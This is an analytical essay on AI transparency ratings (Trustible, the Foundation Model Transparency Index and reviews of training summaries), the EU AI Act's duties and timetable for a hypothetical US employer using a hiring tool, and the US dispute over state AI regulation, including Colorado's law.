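The model scores three out of six. The score would stay at three if its developer deleted the code and left the testing section at Medium, or if the developer removed its two vague statements about data. On the four-point scale, only the boundary between Low and Medium affects the count, and that is where two reasonable reviewers are most likely to disagree. Trustible acknowledged "some degree of subjectivity" in these labels, but the announcement doesn't report any check of how often reviewers agreed. It also says that Trustible weighted separate results for model, data and evaluation transparency to produce the overall label, but doesn't give the weights.

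Trustible's main finding was that most models would not comply with the Act's disclosure rules for general-purpose models. Data was the weakest area. Every model that Trustible expected to count as a systemic risk, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, got the lowest rating for data transparency. Only two model families, OLMo and Aya, had a full public dataset and clear documentation of how it was prepared. Models with open weights did better, and none scored below Medium overall.

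Cohere made Aya by further training mT5, a model from Google, and Trustible rated only what Cohere added. So Aya's data rating, one of the two best, didn't cover the data used to train mT5. Trustible disclosed this and planned to combine the ratings of "parent" and "child" models later.

### Do the ratings measure compliance or safety?

The claim that most models would fail the Act goes further than the evidence. Trustible looked for public documents, but most of what Annexes XI and XII require doesn't have to be public. A developer could have published nothing about its computing power and still had a complete file ready for the AI Office. Trustible acknowledged that developers might share more in confidence, but said it found no public process for requesting it. The lack of a process is a fair complaint for buyers, but it isn't evidence that developers breached the Act.

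The threshold was also unofficial. In Trustible's opinion, a Medium rating would satisfy the Act, but the EU had not settled what counted as sufficient, and Trustible warned that a Medium or High label did not mean a model was compliant. The warning is right for another reason, which is that a count lets a good result make up for a bad one, while the Act treats each duty separately. The invented model could raise its score to five out of six and still break the law by publishing no training summary. The requirements also vary by model, since the EU AI Act's *Annex XI* requires information "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model".

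Trustible was wrong to write that open-source models "are technically exempt from the GPAI requirements". Open-source models that meet the conditions and pose no systemic risk are exempt only from the two documentation duties. Their providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary. A hospital that relied on Trustible's wording might not think to look for the summary. Trustible still had a good reason to keep open models in its ratings, because many developers release the weights but disclose little about the data.

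Nobody has shown that models with higher transparency ratings cause fewer incidents, so a higher rating may not mean a model is safer. Trustible compared its ratings to credit ratings, but those predict repayment, and investors eventually find out whether the borrower paid. A developer can document a poor model thoroughly. A developer that discloses little about a model may also have tested it for safety, as Trustible's findings on GPT-4 show. OpenAI disclosed little about the model's data or design but published an extensive account of its safety testing.

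A rating can also include direct tests. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) described RiskRubric, which grades models from A to F across six areas, including transparency, after running more than 1,000 reliability prompts and 200 adversarial ones. These results are closer to what a hospital wants to know, but general prompts can't replace recordings of its own consultations. Transparency ratings are more useful for deciding what to ask a vendor than for choosing the model.

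### Later scores

In April 2025 Trustible released a second version of its model ratings, covering 39 models, and described it in an unsigned newsletter, *How Will the Next Economic Downturn Impact AI Adoption?* The new version added a separate grade for the EU AI Act, so readers no longer had to judge legal readiness from the general score. It also extended the evaluation criteria to every model. OLMo scored highest, at 80%, and Grok 2 and Grok 3 scored lowest, at 25%. Nearly a quarter of the models scored 10% or less on data.

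Trustible also found that scores were falling from one generation of models to the next, and noted that Stanford's 2025 AI Index had reported the opposite. Different methods may explain this. Stanford's figures came from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual scoring of AI developers by university researchers. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, in which the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of that year's rise from 37 points to 58 to these disclosures. Trustible relied on what developers had already published, so it may have missed most of this new information.

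By December 2025 both projects showed a decline. The Index's average score had dropped to about 41, though this may partly reflect stricter scoring, since Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) acknowledges that the researchers made several indicators harder to meet. Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but no longer does.

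IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, although both release open-weight models. These low scores are compatible with Trustible's finding that every open-weight family reached at least Medium, because the two projects measure different things. Trustible rated the documents for a model family against one law, while the Index rates companies, and its indicators also cover the people who label data, energy use, how customers use the model and its effects on the economy. A developer could publish a good technical paper and score well with Trustible but still lose dozens of points on the Index. The models also differ, since DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 came out after Trustible's first edition.

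Effort also affects the scores. IBM wrote its own report, but the researchers had to compile those for DeepSeek and Alibaba. Wan and colleagues found that companies that write their own reports score considerably higher.

Open-weight developers average about 50 points, against 35 for the rest, but without IBM their average is about 39. So open weights are weak evidence that a developer is open about anything else. The advocacy group ARI, using 21 metrics of its own, gave Meta's open-weight Llama 3.2 the top score of 88.9 out of 100, but Meta finished in the bottom half of the 2025 Index with a later model. David Robusto, who wrote ARI's report, said the biggest lesson was the lack of widely accepted standards for transparency.

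The training summaries that the Act requires now allow a more direct check. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin has graded 64 of them in its *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings*, with separate scores for transparency and usefulness. *Methodology* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains the method and its 242 metrics in full. The weights are as subjective as Trustible's labels, but the authors publish them, so a reader who disagrees can recalculate the scores.

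The Swiss model Apertus scored 90 for transparency and 97 for usefulness. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 66 and 47, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 58 and 49, and DeepSeek-V4 scored 43 and 41. Microsoft's Phi-4, another open-weight model, came last with 32 and 24. Of the 64 summaries, 27 scored below 50 for usefulness. Trustible's finding about data has held up much better than its finding about compliance, since two independent groups using different methods have also found that many leading developers disclose little about their data.

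### Version numbers and customers' own models

Even good documentation describes only one version of a model, which the developer may later change. In the same April 2025 newsletter, Trustible complained that OpenAI had given GPT-4o powerful new image generation, with new copyright risks, without renaming the model. A company that had approved GPT-4o might not have approved it with this feature. Microsoft's cloud service labelled versions by release date but gave only a few bullet points on what had changed.

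Trustible wants AI developers to adopt semantic versioning, the convention software engineers use. A version number, such as 2.4.1, has three parts. A change in the first part means something that worked before may now break, a change in the second usually means a new feature, and a change in the third means a small fix. In *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024) found similar problems among open models, including ambiguous names and training documentation that users couldn't access.

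The proposal would help, but it works less well for models than for ordinary software. Engineers know that removing a function will break the programs that rely on it, but a developer who retrains a model can't know whether it has become worse at recognizing one clinic's drug names. The hospital should therefore rerun its test recordings even after a change in the third part, and ask the vendor for advance notice and the option to stay on the old version for a while.

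A more radical option is "bring your own model", in which a customer runs a model in its own cloud account and connects its vendors' software to it. Trustible predicted in February 2025 that large organisations might prefer this. They could then monitor use in one place, protect private data better, set their own restrictions and avoid paying every vendor a premium for similar AI features. The hospital would also decide when to change model versions. Trustible expected resistance from vendors that regard their prompts as proprietary, rely on specially trained models or make money by reselling AI.

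Trustible assumes that leading models are now largely interchangeable. That may be true for summarising a meeting, but a medical transcription vendor has probably adjusted and tested its prompts with one model, and its error rates may differ with another. Trustible limits its claim to cases where the customer supplies the same model or a very similar one. Even then, the arrangement makes it harder to tell who is responsible for an error. If a wrong dose appears in a note, the vendor and the hospital could each blame the other's prompts or model, so the contract needs to specify who investigates and who retests when either side changes something.

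## Following the EU AI Act and US policy

Companies can agree by contract who investigates an error, but not which laws apply to them. An organisation can work out its position under the EU AI Act by asking, in order, whether the Act applies, whether the organisation is a provider or a deployer, which risk category the use falls in, which duties follow, and when they start. The AI inventory is the natural place to begin, because the answers can differ between two uses of the same product.

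### An American company screening applicants in the EU

Suppose a software company in Ohio buys a tool that ranks job applicants and uses it to hire engineers in Poland. Harte (2025) writes in *What are the obligations for deployers of high-risk artificial intelligence (AI) systems* that the Act covers a deployer outside the EU if someone uses the system's output in the EU. If the company sends the ranked list to managers in Warsaw, the Act applies. If only recruiters in Ohio see the list, it is less clear that anyone uses the output in the EU, even though the rejected applicants live there. In that case, the company should get legal advice rather than assume it is exempt.

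As with the bank's applicant-ranking software, the vendor is the provider, the company is the deployer and the system is high-risk. Most of a deployer's duties are in Article 26. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* lists among them following the provider's instructions, keeping the system's logs, and making sure that any input data the deployer controls is relevant and representative. So if the vendor built the tool for engineering jobs, the company shouldn't use it to hire sales staff. It should also check that the tool handles Polish CVs properly. It must keep the logs for at least six months.

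VDE's *Obligations for deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2026) also lists human oversight, monitoring and transparency among deployers' duties. The company would need a recruiter with the training and authority to overrule the ranking, and it would have to tell applicants that it uses the tool. A private employer doesn't normally have to carry out the Act's fundamental rights impact assessment, which is mainly for public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that score credit or price life and health insurance.

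When the business-data company Crunchbase advertised 95% accuracy for its AI, Gamino-Cheong warned that classification models often do well on past data and then "terribly" on new cases, according to Qwoted. A tool trained on past hires could have the same problem. To monitor for this, the company using it could ask recruiters to assess a random sample of low-ranked applicants without seeing the ranking, and count how many they would have interviewed.

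If the company identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the vendor, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) lists breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights among serious incidents. So a system that unlawfully ranks women lower could cause a serious incident even if nobody is physically hurt.

### How a deployer becomes a provider

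The company's duties would be much heavier if it became the provider. Article 25 describes three ways this can happen:

- The company puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, for example by rebranding the tool and offering it to its subsidiaries. The Act lets the company and the vendor divide the duties differently by contract in this case.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system. Retraining the tool on its own past hires could count, if the vendor didn't plan for the change and the change affects whether the tool meets the Act's requirements.
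- It changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk. A recruiter might start ranking CVs with a general chatbot that the company bought for drafting emails.

The change of purpose is the easiest to make by accident. It wouldn't show up in a list of approved products, because the chatbot is already on it, and it would show up in a list of use cases only if the recruiter reported the new use.

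Openlayer's *EU AI Act obligations for providers vs deployers* (2026), a vendor's guide, oversimplifies when it warns that a company that modifies a chatbot's training data becomes a provider with the full set of duties. Article 25 concerns high-risk systems, and many modifications aren't substantial.

A provider of a recruitment system must manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, write technical documentation and run a quality management system. It must design the system so that people can oversee it, and test its accuracy and security. Before launch, it must assess whether the system conforms to the Act and register it in an EU database. For recruitment systems, the provider can do this assessment without an outside body. After launch, it must keep monitoring the system. Because the Ohio company is outside the EU, it would also have to appoint a representative there.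 The vendor would have to cooperate, but it is still hard to document a model that someone else trained. It would usually be cheaper to have the vendor make the change and confirm in writing that its own assessment covers the change.

Gamino-Cheong told Qwoted that many developers of large language models would love customers to fine-tune the models (train them further) or connect them to the customers' own documents, because "it radically shifts a lot of product liability". He wasn't discussing the Act, and he offered no evidence of the developers' motives. But the incentive is plausible under the Act, because a customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes the provider of the modified version. Connecting a tool to a company's documents is less likely to make the customer a provider unless it also changes the tool's purpose.

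### Trustible's reading in February 2025

Gamino-Cheong does not appear to have published a signed analysis of the Act. Trustible's commentary on it is mostly unsigned, including *The “EU First” Tech Agenda* (2025), a newsletter published ten days after the Act's first compliance date.

From 2 February 2025, organisations had to obey the Act's first bans and its AI literacy requirement, under which staff who work with AI should understand it well enough for their task. The European Commission published its guidelines on the bans only after the bans had taken effect. Trustible rightly told readers that the guidelines weren't binding and that the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the law differently.

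It was less exact about upcoming dates, giving 5 May as the deadline for a code of practice for general-purpose AI models when the Act set 2 May. The final code appeared on 10 July, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025). Trustible also wrote that penalties would start in August 2025, but did not mention that the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until a year later.

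In the newsletter, Trustible mainly argued that the EU was making its first serious move in favour of innovation. It cited the Paris AI summit, where Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced a plan to invest €200 billion in European AI, about a quarter of it from the EU. The Commission was also withdrawing a proposed AI liability directive. Trustible linked this shift to former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness and to the "America First" agenda in the United States.

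Trustible was right about the direction. In September 2025 Draghi called for a pause to the EU's AI rules while officials assessed their drawbacks (Kroet and Genovese, 2025, *Draghi calls for pause to AI Act to gauge risks*). Businesses had also repeatedly asked for a delay. But Trustible suggested only that the new mood might soften the code of practice, and it did not predict the delay to the high-risk duties. Competitiveness was one reason for that delay, but Cooper and colleagues say that problems with the technical standards companies need to show compliance also contributed.

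### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus on AI came into force in July 2026. It postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, now start on 2 August 2028.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans and the AI literacy requirement |
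| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties under Article 50, and enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, and the marking of synthetic content by generators already on the market before August 2026 |
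| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The Ohio company therefore already has some duties. If its tool scores emotions in video interviews, it should switch that feature off. The Act bans AI that infers emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons, and the ban probably covers job interviews. If a chatbot questions applicants, the vendor must make sure they know they are dealing with a machine. The Commission confirmed in July that it would enforce the transparency rules from 2 August, according to *Deployer obligations under the AI Act* (Angene, 2026). The company should also check the amended wording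 on AI literacy, because the Commission had proposed to relax that duty. EU data protection and discrimination law also apply to its hiring, whatever happens to the AI Act.

The delay makes many older guides unreliable on dates. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives 2 August 2026 as the date for full enforcement of the Act, but the high-risk rules have since been delayed. Harte told deployers of high-risk systems to be ready by 2 August 2027, but the deadline for recruitment tools was 2 August 2026 when he wrote and is now 2 December 2027.

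A less obvious change, which may matter more, is that the high-risk duties apply to a system put on the EU market before 2 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. So the Ohio company might never have to meet them for its current tool. It would be unwise to count on this, because vendors update AI products often and one large update could make the duties apply. The rule also gives vendors a reason to launch early and put off improvements. Murphy, in *The EU AI Act Omnibus*, sensibly advises buyers to treat vendors' launch schedules as part of compliance, and to track each duty against its own date. The company could record in its inventory when the tool entered the EU market, and ask the vendor to warn it before substantially modifying the tool.

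Advice about preparation has held up better than advice about deadlines. FinTech Global's *Brussels delays high-risk AI rules, not the rulebook itself* reports that AscentAI, a vendor, thinks companies still need to list their systems, classify the uses and assign responsibility for them. AscentAI calls this a core obligation of the Act, but the Act doesn't require every company to keep such a list, although it's hard to see how a large company could find its high-risk uses without one.

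The Omnibus also makes it easier to test a tool for bias. Such a test may need sensitive data such as ethnicity, and EU privacy law restricts the processing of that data. The AI Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to use it for this purpose where strictly necessary, and the Omnibus widens that permission, with safeguards. It doesn't require anyone to run the test, but the Ohio company has a good reason to ask whether it or the vendor can now do so.

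### Would a moratorium have slowed adoption?

In the United States, the dispute has been about who may regulate AI. On 22 May 2025, the House of Representatives narrowly passed a budget bill that would have stopped states and localities from regulating AI for ten years. Eight days later, Trustible opposed the plan in an unsigned newsletter, *Moratorium on AI would have a negative impact on AI adoption* (2025).

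Trustible argued that a moratorium would slow the adoption of AI, because Congress was unlikely to pass rules of its own and people who distrust AI would be left without visible safeguards. In a poll by Axios and Harris, 77% of Americans wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time. Trustible added that most businesses prefer regulation because it clarifies their liability. It also reported others' argument that overriding state AI laws would make the legal position even less certain, because states could use general laws to get round the ban. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* quoted Darrell West of the Brookings Institution making a similar point about trust and adoption.

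The argument is weakest where it links distrust to lower adoption. The poll asked how fast companies should develop AI, not whether people would use it less without state laws, and Trustible cited no survey for its claim about businesses. AI adoption among the largest US companies has more than quadrupled since 2022, though no comprehensive state AI law was in force for most of that time. State laws might still encourage adoption in cautious sectors.

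In a narrower comment of his own, Gamino-Cheong told Qwoted that "a lack of universal AI policies is a major blocker" for risk-averse sectors such as healthcare, and that he expects future regulation to resemble cybersecurity practice. A single federal standard would address his complaint at least as well as fifty different state laws, so his comment isn't quite an argument for state laws. The 2025 moratorium would have blocked those laws without creating a federal standard.

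Supporters of the moratorium worried about the cost of complying with many different laws. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, counted more than 1,000 pending AI measures and warned in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* that such a patchwork would harm new businesses, competition and investment. Many of the state bills would have required a business to write a risk management plan and an impact assessment for every covered use of AI, according to the R Street Institute's *How state AI regulations threaten innovation, free speech, and knowledge creation*. *How the U.S. One Big Beautiful Bill Will Shape AI Regulation* added that some of this work would be "safety theater", which would cost money without making anyone safer.

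The figure of 1,000 bills overstates the problem, because most bills never become law. Morgan Lewis' *Top Data Privacy, AI Developments of 2025* (2025) noted that by mid-2025 only Colorado and Texas had comprehensive frameworks. The same article quotes a privacy lawyer who compares AI with data privacy, where 20 different state laws already make it hard to build one compliance programme. That comparison is stronger evidence than the number of bills. The cost probably falls hardest on small companies, which need the same legal advice but have smaller budgets. A moratorium would have removed only part of that cost, though, since Thierer himself expected states to stay free to pass technology-neutral rules.

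Trustible has an interest here, since state laws bring it customers. Yet a few weeks earlier it had reported in *A unified standard for AI Agent interactions* (2025) that regulation wasn't the main reason most organisations did governance work. It had heard at a privacy conference that weak regulation was leading many of them to write more policies, because they feared buying untrustworthy products. A year later, it said in a press release that regulatory pressure was speeding up sales. Both could be true, but Trustible isn't a good judge of which rules are needed, because it sees demand for its product whether rules are weak or strong.

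### The executive order and Colorado's new law

The Senate removed the moratorium from the budget bill by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. A second attempt to pass it, during talks on the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Techyes' *Trump signs AI executive order pushing to ban state laws*.

President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. Gibson Dunn's *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025) explains that it tells the administration to work with Congress on a law that would preempt, or override, conflicting state laws. The order also ties federal funding to how a state regulates AI and names Colorado's AI Act as an example of a bad law. In January 2026, the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

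An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Colorado said at first that it would press ahead, as Axios' *Colorado bucks Trump's AI order* (2025) reported. But industry had criticised the law since 2024, and in August 2025 the legislature had already delayed its start from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's xAI then challenged the law in court, and the Justice Department joined the case in April 2026. In May, Colorado replaced the law before it took effect. Federal pressure probably contributed to the retreat, but it wasn't the only cause.

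Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) compares the two versions of the law. The original required deployers to avoid "algorithmic discrimination", adopt a risk management policy and complete impact assessments. The replacement drops these requirements and relies on disclosure and existing discrimination law. It covers fewer kinds of decisions but more kinds of technology. Even a simple scoring formula can be covered if it processes personal data and materially influences a decision.

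If the Ohio company also hires in Colorado, it will have to tell applicants before it uses the ranking tool. Rejected applicants can ask for their data, correct errors and have a person review the decision. The state's attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation, although companies usually get 60 days to fix a problem first. The company could use the same recruiter for these reviews and for human oversight in the EU, but it would need separate notices.

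The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. According to Truyo, the attorney general began formal rulemaking in August to settle details such as when a tool "materially influences" a decision. In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, said in a proposed policy statement that federal law may preempt even the new version. A proposed statement can't cancel a state law, so Arnold & Porter advises companies to prepare for January anyway.

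### Trustible's policy predictions for 2025

In another unsigned newsletter, *Predicting the Future*, Trustible predicted in January 2025 that US policy would not split between Republican and Democratic states, because the bills in Texas and Virginia closely resembled Colorado's law. It also expected states to copy each other.

Other states largely failed to copy Colorado's model. Virginia's Republican governor vetoed the state's bill in March 2025, calling it burdensome. Texas passed a much weaker law than the one it first considered, and a discrimination claim under it requires proof of intent. Connecticut passed a law in 2026 that focuses on employment. Colorado itself abandoned the model. Trustible was closer to the truth about party politics, since Democratic-led Colorado retreated too, and half of the 260 state lawmakers who asked Congress to drop the moratorium were Republicans. It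 also correctly expected a lot of state activity, though that was easy to predict.

By May 2025 Trustible had noticed that states wanted to narrow their rules, a conclusion that has held up well. But it overstated the evidence by saying Colorado had made changes when a legislator had only introduced a bill, which later failed.

Trustible also predicted that Congress would not pass sweeping AI rules in the next couple of years, and that federal agencies such as the FTC would be much less active on AI while policy became more centralised. It was right about Congress in 2025 and about centralisation, but it did not foresee that agencies would use their powers against the states. The Justice Department has since challenged Colorado's first AI law in court, and the FTC has questioned whether the state's second is legally valid.
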